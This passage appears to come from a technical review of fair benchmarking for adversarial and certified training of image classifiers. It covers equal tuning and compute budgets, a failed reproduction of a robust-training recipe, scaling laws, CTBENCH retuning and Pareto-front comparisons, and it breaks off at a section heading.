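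Giving each method the same number of tuning trials doesn't make a comparison fair if one method's search range is badly chosen. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, tuned the optimiser AdamW over a narrow range and a broad one. With 20 trials, the narrow range typically gave 76.7% accuracy for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, while the broad one gave 75.7%. For a vision transformer, the gap was 1.6 points. The broad range contains every setting in the narrow one, so it would catch up with enough trials, but with 20 it makes the same optimiser look worse.

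Dahl and colleagues regard the tuning procedure, including the search range, as part of the algorithm. They warn that researchers who propose a method also control the baselines and can accidentally weaken them. To test whether one setting could work across tasks, they sampled 100 settings for each of four optimisers and picked the one that performed best across eight tasks. On its worst task, the chosen setting did 17% to 24% worse in relative terms, depending on the optimiser, than the best setting for that task.

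Both methods also need to be tuned for accuracy under the same attack rather than clean accuracy, which barely responds to weight decay. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) reports that lowering the learning rate improved robustness by up to 64% against attacks computed on another network, while raising it improved robustness by up to 28% against attacks that query the target network directly. A baseline tuned for one of these attackers could look weak against the other.

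The tuning budget can be counted in trials or in computing time. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, one run of PGD training with averaging takes about 7,000 seconds, and the fastest single-step method takes 1,800. An equal time budget would allow the fast method nearly four trials for each trial of PGD training. This is reasonable for a claim that a method gives more robustness for the same computing time, but it would bias a claim about the highest robustness each method can reach. Twenty trials of PGD training with averaging would take about 39 hours on the benchmark's hardware, so giving each method the same number of trials is practical, at least for small networks.

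### Studies that tuned the baselines

In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) tuned every method they compared, although they studied ordinary image classification with little training data. For each of eight specialised methods and a plain baseline, they searched for the best learning rate, weight decay and batch size on each of six datasets. Every method got the same number of trials on a given dataset, either 100 or 250, scored on validation images. The tuned baseline beat seven of the specialised methods and was competitive with the eighth.

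Earlier papers had often used default settings for the baseline. On a version of CIFAR-10 with 500 training images, typical defaults gave about 46% accuracy and the best settings about 58%. The best settings were close to values at which training failed, so a cautious manual search could easily miss them. The specialised methods may have been at some disadvantage because most had extra settings to tune within the same number of trials, though a user would have to tune those settings too.

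*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) comes close to comparing PGD training and TRADES with both methods retuned. It covers 40 pretrained networks that were adversarially trained on six small datasets, using either TRADES or PGD training with a version of the attack that adapts its step size. The settings were tuned separately for each configuration, which the paper presents as an improvement on earlier robustness benchmarks that used a single setting for everything.

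TRADES did better overall, and its advantage grew with the size of the network. On attention-based networks, the two methods were about equal. This supports the view that TRADES has a real advantage and that the result of Pang and colleagues' matched comparison wasn't due to chance. But the ranking combines clean accuracy with accuracy under several kinds of attack and image corruption, so it doesn't show how much robustness TRADES adds at equal clean accuracy. Tuning used a fixed amount of computing, so networks that took more computing to train got fewer trials. That makes comparisons between large and small networks less reliable than comparisons of the two losses on the same network.

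The experiments in *SORA*, a paper on fast adversarial training, deliberately favour the baselines. Many baselines got at least as much search time as the proposed method, and they could use different settings on different datasets, while the proposed method used a single setting throughout. The argument for the single setting is that a fast method loses much of its advantage over PGD training if it needs a long search on every new dataset. If the proposed method wins even so, undertuned baselines are an unlikely explanation.

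Tuning budgets leave out the tuning researchers do while inventing a method. Dahl and colleagues point out that someone who tries 1,000 ideas on a few tasks and keeps the one that works "without much tuning" has already done a great deal of tuning. PGD training also has a hidden advantage, because many groups have spent years improving its settings on CIFAR-10. Dahl and colleagues suggest testing methods on tasks that were not used to develop them. *SORA* partly does this by searching for settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and then evaluating all methods on datasets and architectures that earlier work had not used.

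## Unequal training budgets and a result that could not be reproduced

Two methods given the same number of tuning trials can still differ greatly in how much computation each run uses. In adversarial training, most of the computation goes into the attack, so the number of epochs alone is a poor measure of total computation.

### Counting the cost of a run

To take one gradient step, PGD passes the batch forwards through the network to get the loss, then backwards to get the gradient. An attack with $K$ steps needs $K$ such pairs of passes, and the weight update needs one more. Ordinary training needs only the update. Measured in epochs of ordinary training, a run therefore costs about

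$$\text{cost} \approx \text{epochs} \times (K+1)$$

Consistent with this, *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports that PGD training time per epoch grows linearly with the number of attack steps.

The formula somewhat overstates the computation required. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) made a finer count in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measuring FLOPs (individual arithmetic operations) and expressing them in forward passes. Computing gradients for the weights takes about two forward passes, but the attack needs only the gradient for the image, which takes about one. Ten attack steps therefore take 20 forward passes. TRADES needs one more for the output on the unaltered image and 6 for an update that processes both versions of the image. The total is 27, nine times the 3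 that ordinary training needs. By the same reasoning, ten-step PGD training takes 23 and single-step training takes 5.

| Run | Attack steps | Cost by the simple formula | Cost by the finer count |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 200 epochs | 10 | 2,200 | 1,533 |
| TRADES, 76 epochs | 10 | 836 | 684 |
| Single-step training, 30 epochs | 1 | 60 | 50 |

(Both costs are in epochs of ordinary training on the same network.)

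The PGD run has less than seven times as many epochs as the single-step run but uses more than 30 times as much compute. It also uses more than twice as much compute as the TRADES run.

More computation doesn't always help a method. In the original comparison, PGD training used 1,600 units of computation by the simple formula (200 epochs with 7 attack steps), nearly twice as much as TRADES. The extra training was harmful because of robust overfitting.

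### Why equal epochs can be unfair

Giving both methods the same number of epochs doesn't make the comparison fair if they start to overfit at different times. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, compared mixup with ordinary crops and flips, using weight averaging for both. Robust accuracy with crops and flips slowly declined after the learning rate dropped, while with mixup it rose until the end and finished higher. Which method looks better can therefore depend on the number of epochs. It is fairer to give both the same maximum budget and stop each where it performs best on validation images.

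The meaning of an epoch also changes when researchers add synthetic images, usually made by a diffusion model (a type of image generator). *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) counts 50,000 images as one epoch, however many synthetic images are available. With one million synthetic images, each epoch on CIFAR-10 contains 15,000 real images and 35,000 synthetic ones, so it takes as much computation as an epoch without synthetic data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) instead trained for 3,000 epochs on datasets of every size, so the larger datasets also got more computation. It reports separate experiments that increased only the computation.

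Even when two runs train for the same number of epochs on the same amount of data, the number of weight updates depends on the batch size. A run of 200 epochs with batches of 128 makes about 78,000 updates, while a run of 400 epochs with batches of 1,024 makes fewer than 20,000 but takes twice as much computation.

The results of Wang and colleagues show how much the training budget can add to an apparent gain. They replaced an older diffusion model with a newer one and trained WRN-70-16, a wide residual network with 267 million weights. With one million synthetic images and 400 epochs, it reached 65.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) had reported 63.74% for a network of the same size trained with the same number of images and epochs. With 50 million images and 2,000 epochs, Wang and colleagues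 reached 70.69%, while the previous best network had reached 66.11% with 100 million images and the same number of epochs.

These two comparisons show gains of 1.8 and 4.6 points. Comparing 70.69% with 63.74% would overstate the gain at 7 points, because more than 5 of those points come from Wang and colleagues' own larger budget, with five times the computation and fifty times the images.

Network size has an effect of similar magnitude. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports 50.64% for a ResNet-18 without synthetic images and 57.14% for WRN-70-16. Under the paper's main recipe, the large network took 6 hours to train and the small one took 22 minutes on the same hardware. With 100 million synthetic images and 2,000 epochs, the small network reached 58.50%, so the added data and longer training more than made up for its small size.

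Weight averaging needs memory for a second copy of the weights but adds almost no computation, so comparing training compute won't show that only one method uses it. Researchers should use the same averaging, network size and training data for all methods, or report the effect of each separately.

### The rebuilt recipe

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied how much additional computation improves robustness. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using more than 10,000 GPU hours. They varied the loss (PGD training or TRADES), the network size (four options), the activation function (two), the number of attack steps (1, 2, 5, 7 or 10), the schedule (two) and whether the training data included a million synthetic images. These options give 320 combinations, so they trained one network for each.

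One combination was meant to reproduce the 2021 recipe of Gowal and colleagues, who had reported 63.58% robust accuracy. It reached 59.92% under AutoAttack, and the best of the 320 networks reached only 60.14%.

Like the original, the rebuilt run used WRN-70-16, the same million synthetic images, TRADES with ten attack steps, 400 epochs and weight averaging at the same rate. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote the training code themselves, compared it with the released code and followed another programmer's published advice on reproducing the setup. They checked everything again when the results didn't agree, but some differences remained.

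| Setting | Original | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | SiLU | GELU |
| Software | JAX | PyTorch, newly written |
| Attack used in training | ten steps with the Adam optimiser | ten steps of PGD |
| Runs | better of two | one |
| Images for choosing the checkpoint | 1,024 validation images | part of the test set |
| Final test | lower result of two sets of attacks | AutoAttack |
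| Batch size and initial learning rate | 1,024 and 0.4 | not reported |

Debenedetti and colleagues say the original recipe used GELU, but Gowal and colleagues used SiLU. Both functions are smooth and similar in shape, so a difference of several points would be surprising, though nobody has tested the swap in this recipe.

The differences in selection and testing can't explain the shortfall either. Keeping the better of two runs probably added about 0.2 points to the original figure. Choosing the checkpoint on test images and using a slightly weaker final test would both have raised the rebuilt score.

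Chance is also unlikely to explain the shortfall of 3.66 points. When Gowal and colleagues trained ten smaller networks without synthetic images, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.39 points. At that spread, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.55 points, and the shortfall is more than six times as large.

### Brittle recipe or hidden difference

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the recipe is brittle, meaning that small changes in the training setup can ruin the result. If so, other groups that changed the recipe should have lost several points too. The table shows four versions of the recipe, all using WRN-70-16, a million synthetic images and 400 epochs.

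| Source | What differs from the original | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | (original) | 63.58% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | differences listed above | 59.92% |
| Pang and colleagues (2022) | PyTorch, batches of 512, squared-error loss | 63.35% and 63.74% |
| Wang and colleagues | PyTorch, batches of 512, newer diffusion model | 65.54% |

Pang and colleagues changed the software, the batch size, the learning rate and part of the loss, yet came within 0.25 points of the original with both trade-off weights they tried. Their new loss could have hidden a shortfall, but probably not a large one, since it raised the average robust accuracy of TRADES by only 0.3 points on a ResNet-18. They also varied the trade-off weight from 2 to 6 on a smaller network, and the average robust accuracy stayed between 60.1% and 61.1%. If the recipe were brittle, these changes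 should have affected the results more.

The attack used in training doesn't seem to be critical. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Wang and colleagues' recipe uses ordinary PGD steps.

The length of the original run is also unclear. Gowal and colleagues give 400 epochs, but the 2022 paper by Pang and colleagues lists the same 63.58% result at 800. If 800 is right, the rebuilt network trained for only half as many epochs. That still wouldn't explain the shortfall, because Wang and colleagues gained only 0.6 points on their smaller network when they doubled both the epochs and the batch size.

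An undetected difference in the implementation is therefore the more likely explanation. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two successful PyTorch versions build on the same public code and could share a crucial detail that the published descriptions leave out. In that case the recipe would tolerate changes to its main settings but still be hard to rebuild from a description. The rebuilt code could also contain a bug.

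Researchers could find the cause by starting from the public code and replacing one component at a time with the rebuilt version until the accuracy drops. Debenedetti and colleagues report that training WRN-70-16 for 400 epochs takes more than 16 days on four graphics cards. The smaller WRN-28-10 needs about a seventh as much computation, so each test would take a little over two days. Researchers could compare each result with the 60.73% that the original recipe reached on that network.

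The failed reproduction weakens the claim that the published description is enough to train such a network. It doesn't weaken the claim about the robustness of the original networks, because Gowal and colleagues released them and anyone can test them with attacks.

The hidden difference also affects what can be concluded from the 320 runs about computation. Debenedetti and colleagues took the most robust network at each level of computation and fitted a power law, with robust accuracy proportional to $\text{FLOPs}^{0.01}$. Ten times the computation would multiply accuracy by 1.023, raising 60% to about 61.4%. If the hidden difference hurt large runs more than small ones, the true exponent is higher.

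Debenedetti and colleagues trained every network with weight averaging for 400 epochs and every network without it for 100. They list averaging among the choices that matter when there are no synthetic images, but its effect is confounded with that of training four times as long.

### Scaling laws as baselines

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a more detailed law to a much larger experiment. They trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For images of a given quality, the law predicts the test loss $L$ (a mix of the losses on clean and attacked images) from the number of weights $N$ and the number of training images $D$:

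$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The constants come from fitting the formula to the results. Better images lower $B$ and $E$.

The compute needed for a run is proportional to $N \times D$, so with a fixed compute budget a larger network has to train on fewer images. Minimising $L$ under that constraint gives the best network size and number of images. With good synthetic images, both grow roughly as the square root of the budget.

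By this rule, Wang and colleagues' record network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same number of FLOPs to train a network with 79 million weights, instead of 267 million, on more images. They kept the same loss and training attack. Their network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points above the record, with almost the same clean accuracy.

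This comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the new run also used slightly better synthetic images. But among the study's own networks at that budget, robust accuracy rose as the networks got smaller and the datasets larger, so the division of the budget between the two probably accounts for part of the gain. A new loss that beats an old record by a point on the same training budget could also owe its lead to how that budget was divided.

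For a stricter baseline, researchers can use the scaling law to predict how well the standard method would perform with the new method's budget, divided in the best way, and credit the new method only with any improvement beyond that prediction. Fitting the law took Bartoldson and colleagues more than 200 training runs, and they caution that it should be tested on other datasets and types of network. Groups that use wide residual networks and similar synthetic images on CIFAR-10 could reuse the published fit.

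The two scaling studies agree more closely on how slowly robustness grows than on its level. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71%. By their formula for computation, it used at least about five times as much as the 71.59% network and gained 2.1 points, where the exponent of 0.01 would predict 1.2. But starting from the rebuilt network's 59.92%, the same exponent predicts only 61% with five times the computation. Wang and colleagues had reached 70.69% with that budget. A power law fitted to one recipe and one set of images is a poor guide to what other recipes can achieve.

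Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited computation. When three members of the team classified the attacked images that had fooled the best network, they also got many wrong. They estimated human accuracy at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly classify every image the network had classified correctly. Some of the attacked images no longer clearly showed the labeled object.

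### Plotting robust accuracy against compute

Some recent papers control the budget in simpler ways. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) attacks only a quarter of the images in each batch, those near the decision boundary. On handwritten digits, the network reached 91.25% accuracy under 40-step PGD, about the same as when every image was attacked (91.14%). A control that attacked a random quarter of each batch reached 88.98%, so the choice of images adds 2.3 points at the same attack budget. The paper reports a roughly threefold saving in compute. This fits the simple formula, in which compute per batch falls from 11 units to 3.5 with ten attack steps.

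*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) tests a new training term with 1, 20 and 50 million synthetic images, which shows whether a gain remains when the baseline also has plenty of data. The new term uses a diffusion model during training, so a full account of the training budget would have to include that model's computation as well as the number of images.

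*SORA* compares fast methods with one another and treats ten-step PGD training and TRADES as upper bounds. This suits a claim about training with little compute, because the fast methods don't have to match a run that uses many times more.

A plot of robust accuracy against computation would make these comparisons easier to read. Researchers would train both methods at several compute budgets, from small to the largest available, and choose the network size, number of images and stopping point separately for each method and budget. Every point should come from a complete run, because a checkpoint from halfway through a long run hasn't had the final learning rate cuts that a shorter run would have had. Averaging over several seeds at each budget would show whether the gap between the curves is larger than chance would produce.

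The horizontal axis should show total FLOPs, counted the same way for both methods, on a logarithmic scale. Debenedetti and colleagues count every backward pass as two forward passes, while Bartoldson and colleagues count the attack's backward passes as one, so their totals aren't directly comparable. Debenedetti and colleagues also leave out the compute used to make synthetic images, because many runs can share the images. That is reasonable when both methods use the same images, but when only one does, it understates that method's compute.

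The vertical distance between the curves is the robustness gained at equal compute, and the horizontal distance is the compute saved at equal robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues gained 0.9 points at Wang and colleagues' budget and matched the older network's robustness with 20% fewer FLOPs. The curves can also cross. A budget of 60 ordinary epochs allows 30 epochs of single-step training but fewer than 6 of ten-step PGD training, so the single-step method could easily give the more robust network at that budget and still give the less robust one at a budget of 2,000.

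Each threat model needs its own plot. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* proposes a penalty that avoids the attack's gradient steps. On handwritten digits, the penalty matched 40-step adversarial training against small changes measured by their Euclidean length. When the change to each pixel was limited instead, multi-step training did better at every limit tested, with a lead of 35 points at a limit of 0.15.

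## Certified training retuned and compared by trade-off curves

A plot of robust accuracy against compute leaves out clean accuracy, which most robust training methods let the user trade for robustness. In TRADES, a weight controls this trade-off, and certified training has several similar settings. The result of a comparison therefore depends on the trade-off researchers choose for each method. Mao and colleagues retuned the main certified training methods under the same conditions in CTBENCH, and Kaulen and colleagues then compared the methods over a range of trade-offs.

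### Training on interval bounds

PGD training uses the worst change that an attack happens to find, so it can underestimate the possible damage. Certified training uses a ceiling that the damage can't exceed. Interval bound propagation (IBP), on which the other methods in this section build, calculates the ceiling like this:

1. Replace each pixel value with a range that extends by the perturbation limit in both directions.
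2. Pass the ranges through the network. If a layer computes $Wx+b$ and its inputs lie within $r$ of $c$, its outputs lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc+b$. Where the network sets negative signals to zero, do this to both ends of the range.
3. From the final ranges, work out the smallest possible margin between the score of the correct label and that of every other label.
4. Compute the loss from these smallest margins and update the weights.

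If all the smallest margins are positive, no allowed change can alter the answer, and the image is certified. Mao and colleagues give the example of a toy network that outputs $2-\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the maximum and the output both lie between 0 and 2, which proves that the output is never negative.

The ranges are often wider than necessary because the calculation lets every neuron take its extreme value independently of the others. If two neurons carry the same signal, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1. Tighter bounds exist, but Mao, Müller and colleagues point out in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that training on them usually gives worse results.

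The original version of IBP mixes the interval loss with the ordinary loss on unaltered images:

$$L = \kappa\,L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The perturbation limit starts at zero and rises over many epochs, a phase called ramp-up, while $\kappa$ falls from 1 to 0. Several later papers dropped the clean loss and trained on the interval loss alone.

CROWN-IBP keeps the intervals for the inner layers but computes tighter bounds on the final output with CROWN, which encloses each neuron's response between straight lines. SABR runs a PGD attack and then passes only a small box around the attacked image through the network. A ratio $\tau$ sets the size of that box relative to the full range. MTL-IBP adds the interval loss and the PGD loss, with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. When $\tau$ or $\alpha$ is close to zero, training closely resembles PGD training.

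The training losses in SABR and MTL-IBP are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, because they don't cover every allowed change to the input. Any robustness guarantee for these networks has to come from a verifier run after training.

### Common conditions in CTBENCH

Papers on certified training have often copied their competitors' results from earlier publications, even when the verifier or its time limit differed. Mao and colleagues instead implemented six methods in one codebase: the four above, plus TAPS and STAPS, which use intervals for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest. For each dataset and radius, all six methods used the same seven-layer network, number of epochs and learning rate. They then ran the same verifier on all the trained networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

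They chose each method's remaining settings by grid search to maximise certified accuracy. They also corrected two batch normalisation errors in published code. Some programs computed the normalisation from fragments of a batch, and some recomputed it with different statistics in the middle of an update.

Certified accuracy rose above the published figure in 26 of 30 comparisons. The older methods often gained most, which reduced the lead of the newer ones. The table shows the best certified accuracy among SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP minus that of IBP.

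| Dataset and radius | Lead in published figures (points) | Lead after retuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

About 70% of the lead over IBP disappeared at the larger radius on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the choice of seed could explain the rest. Most of the lead remained at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet.

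Retuning reversed the ranking of CROWN-IBP and SABR on TinyImageNet. CROWN-IBP's published certified accuracy was 17.9%, 2.5 points below SABR's. After retuning, CROWN-IBP reached 22.1% and SABR reached 21.0%. When results are averaged over three seeds, CROWN-IBP still leads, but only by about half a point.

Mao and colleagues warn that the gains from tuning and from the corrected code can't be fully separated, because the corrections allow settings that the old code couldn't use. In the one case they broke down, IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new code, and tuning raised this to 93.80%, so nearly all of that gain came from tuning.

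Tuning for certified accuracy alone also lowered clean accuracy for five of the six methods at 2/255, compared with the original publications. CROWN-IBP gained 3.1 points of certified accuracy but lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy, so it isn't obvious that a user should prefer the new network.

### Dominance and crossing fronts

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one. Anyone who cares only about these two accuracies should then prefer it. If each network is better on one accuracy, neither dominates, and the choice depends on what the user needs.

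A method's Pareto front consists of the settings that none of its other settings dominate. The following numbers are invented to show how to compare two fronts. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Invented method | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84%, 48% | 80%, 52% | 72%, 54% |
| B | 82%, 47% | 78%, 53% | 74%, 57% |

A paper that reported only setting 3 for A and setting 1 for B would show A ahead by 7 points in robust accuracy. With setting 1 for A and setting 3 for B, it would show B ahead by 9 points, and the measurements would be correct in both cases.

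Comparing the methods at equal clean accuracy removes this freedom. At 80% clean accuracy, A has a robust accuracy of 52%. B has no network there, but linear interpolation between its first two settings gives 50%, so A leads by 2 points. At 76%, interpolation gives 53% for A and 55% for B, so B leads by 2 points. The fronts cross at a clean accuracy of about 78.4%, so A is better for users who need more clean accuracy than that, and B is better for the others.

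The straight line is a fair substitute for a missing network, because picking one of the two neighbouring networks at random for each image would give the average of their clean accuracies and at least the average of their robust accuracies. Training a network at the missing point is still better, since it may well outperform the line.

Earlier papers also used trade-off curves. Mao and colleagues plotted them for three methods at 2/255, and Nurlanov had already argued in *Adaptive Certified Training* for a new method on the grounds that its curve was better. These curves came from varying a few settings, so a poor choice of the other settings could have lowered a whole curve.

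### Three searches of 100 trials

Kaulen and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the optimiser, the length of ramp-up, the perturbation limit used in training and each method's own weights together, with wide ranges for all of them. For each of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, they ran three searches of 100 trials on every benchmark and merged the three resulting trade-off fronts. In each trial they trained a network from scratch and measured its clean and certified accuracy. After ten random trials, a statistical model predicted both accuracies for untried settings, and the search next tried the setting expected to extend the front most.

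The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The last column contains one network from each front. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Method | Earlier publications | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84%, 52.85% | 67.49%, 55.99% | 69.18%, 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52%, 53.97% | 67.60%, 57.11% | 76.33%, 60.94% |
| SABR | 79.24%, 62.84% | 77.86%, 63.61% | 81.96%, 64.11% |
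| MTL-IBP | 80.11%, 63.24% | 78.82%, 64.41% | 79.87%, 64.54% |

CROWN-IBP improved most. Kaulen and colleagues report a gain of nearly 6 points in clean accuracy over the best earlier result, but the network they compare with the published result gains 5.3 points in clean accuracy (from 71.52% to 76.78%) and 5.9 points in certified accuracy (from 53.97% to 59.86%).

The published network also had a different architecture and a longer training schedule, so this comparison is confounded. Kaulen and colleagues removed most of the doubt by training CROWN-IBP with earlier settings in their own code, which gave 67.26% clean accuracy and 57.82% accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack, so the retuned network dominates the rerun however good the verifier is.

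Another network on the CROWN-IBP front has the same certified accuracy as CTBENCH's, 57.11%, but a clean accuracy of 77.69%, compared with 67.60% in CTBENCH. The two groups used different versions of the method, because Kaulen and colleagues left out a shortcut that saves computation. But the search ranges alone could explain much of the 10-point gap in clean accuracy. In the three CROWN-IBP settings that Kaulen and colleagues report for 2/255, the clean loss still has at least 63% of the total weight when ramp-up ends, while CTBENCH's grid allowed at most 30%.

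The search range for SABR on TinyImageNet was also too narrow. Mao and colleagues kept the box ratio from earlier work, 0.4, and their procedure only allowed increasing it. The wider search selected ratios of 0.001 to 0.002. Clean accuracy rose from 30.6% to 40.6% and certified accuracy from 21.0% to 28.9%, although other settings changed too. A grid search can miss the best settings if its range is too narrow, as Dahl and colleagues' results with narrow and broad ranges for AdamW also suggest.

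With these gains, the newer methods seem to represent less progress over CROWN-IBP. In the published figures for 2/255, the best certified accuracy in the table was 9.3 points above CROWN-IBP's. The lead was 7.3 points in CTBENCH and is 3.7 between the best points of the new fronts. The lead over plain IBP is still 8.6 points, so the newer methods have a real advantage at this radius. Every network on the joint front, which is computed from all the methods' networks together, was trained with SABR or MTL-IBP.

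Kaulen and colleagues recommend SABR for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy, but the evidence for choosing between these two is thinner. At 2/255, their highest certified accuracies are 64.49% and 64.61%, a difference well within the spread between seeds. The recommendation has better support on TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP reaches 30.7% certified accuracy against 28.9% for SABR, while SABR has the higher clean accuracy.

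The search method may have put the newer methods at a disadvantage. Fully verifying every trial would have taken too long, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the trials with fast verifiers and used the slow one only for the final candidates. The fast verifiers miss more proofs on SABR and MTL-IBP networks. With its published settings at 2/255, MTL-IBP had a certified accuracy of 50.1% under CROWN, about 13 points below the published result from full verification. For IBP, the shortfall was at most about 4 points. Among the ten MTL-IBP networks on the 2/255 front, the rank correlation between the fast and slow scores was only 0.33, so the search may have discarded settings that would have ranked higher under the slow verifier.

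The same number of trials had to cover 12 settings for IBP and 14 for SABR and MTL-IBP. CROWN-IBP was still improving at 2/255 when its trials ran out. The area under its front grew by 2.9% over the last 25 trials of each search, while the MTL-IBP front no longer changed. CROWN-IBP's remaining deficit may therefore be partly due to insufficient tuning.

### Four methods on one front at 8/255

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods have networks on the joint front. The table gives the networks at the two ends of each method's front and one from the middle, again with clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

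| Method | Highest clean accuracy | Middle | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 62.20%, 28.33% | 56.87%, 32.83% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 61.43%, 28.72% | 55.11%, 33.77% | 49.73%, 34.78% |
| SABR | 59.12%, 28.68% | 58.12%, 31.55% | 54.93%, 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 58.82%, 32.55% | 55.03%, 34.72% | 51.87%, 35.74% |

Three of the methods have a network with a clean accuracy of almost exactly 55%. The certified accuracy of that network is 35.0% for SABR, 34.7% for MTL-IBP and 33.8% for CROWN-IBP. Linear interpolation between the IBP networks on either side of 55% also gives about 33.8%. The newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, are therefore roughly a percentage point ahead at this clean accuracy.

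The order changes at the high end of clean accuracy. The CROWN-IBP network with 61.43% clean accuracy dominates the SABR network with 59.12%, and neither SABR nor MTL-IBP has a network above 60%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP, the oldest of the four, is among the best choices for users who put clean accuracy first. This may overrate IBP, because lowering $\alpha$ should push MTL-IBP further towards clean accuracy, and its front may stop at 58.82% only because the search didn't find good settings beyond it.

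When methods perform similarly, a single lucky run can also be enough to put one on the joint front. Kaulen and colleagues ran each trial once. When they retrained the 2/255 front settings with three seeds each, some of the averages dominated others, so the original fronts had included lucky runs and probably excluded unlucky ones. The presence of all four methods on the 8/255 front is good evidence that they perform about equally well, which agrees with CTBENCH, but it doesn't show that each is best for some group of users.

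### A front for the TRADES weight

The same comparison would suit PGD training and TRADES. Changing the TRADES weight moves TRADES along its trade-off curve, and changing the perturbation limit used in training does the same for PGD training.

The mismatched stopping points confound the original results, in which the TRADES network with weight 1 dominated the PGD-trained baseline. The network with weight 6 had a much larger lead in robustness but lower clean accuracy than the baseline, so it didn't dominate.

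In Gowal and colleagues' later experiment, each of the two PGD networks beats the TRADES network on either clean accuracy or robustness and loses on the other. When they raised the training limit for PGD training, robustness rose by about 0.8 points for each point of clean accuracy lost. If that rate held at slightly larger limits, PGD training would be about 0.6 points more robust than TRADES at the same clean accuracy. Two networks are too few to trust this extrapolation, and researchers would need to train PGD networks with still larger limits to check it.

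A full search may not be necessary. To check their own procedure, Kaulen and colleagues kept the published MTL-IBP settings and varied only $\alpha$, using 20 values between one millionth and 1. At 8/255, the front from the 300-trial search was merely competitive with this sweep, and at 2/255 it was better in places. The sweep works only if the other settings are already good. For TRADES and PGD training, researchers could first tune the learning rate and weight decay for both methods, then sweep the TRADES weight and the training limit with equal numbers of runs. They should retune at a few points along each front, because the best weight decay may change with the balance.

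The trade-off curves would plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Running several seeds at each point would show whether a gap between curves is larger than chance variation between seeds, and would keep lucky runs from defining a curve.

### Fronts tuned on test images

Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings on the test images, as Mao and colleagues had done, to keep their results comparable with earlier work. They call the practice "clearly problematic" and tried to measure how much it inflates the results. They set aside a random 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images for validation, repeated the searches on those images, and tested the chosen networks on the test set.

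At 2/255, the fronts tuned on test images dominated those tuned on validation images for all four methods, and at 8/255 they almost always did. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new images.

Some inflation is certain, because the best of many scores on the same images is partly due to luck. But the two sets of searches probably also differed in the amount of training data. Holding out 20% of the 50,000 images leaves 40,000 for training, and Kaulen and colleagues describe no retraining on the full set after the settings were chosen. Their search procedure is part of *CTRAIN*, a software library from RWTH Aachen University. The library's worked example splits off the validation images, runs the search on the remainder, loads the chosen network and tests it without retraining it. That example is for users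 and is not the script behind the paper, so the confound is likely but unproven.

Training on fewer images would usually lower both clean and certified accuracy. Removing the test images from the selection would lower both as well. The observed dominance therefore shows that the whole procedure of holding out images and not retraining gives worse networks, but not how much of the loss comes from each cause.

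A repeat of the experiment could separate the two causes by taking each setting chosen on validation data, retraining it on all 50,000 images and testing it once. This would close whatever part of the gap to the fronts tuned on test images came from the missing training data, and any gap that remained would come from selection on the test set. The fronts at 2/255 contain 42 settings in total, so training each with three seeds would take 126 runs, compared with 1,200 for the original searches.

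Tuning on test images does less harm to the ranking of the four methods than to their absolute accuracies, because all four had the same opportunity to benefit. But it would bias a comparison with a method tuned on validation images.

### The cost of a front

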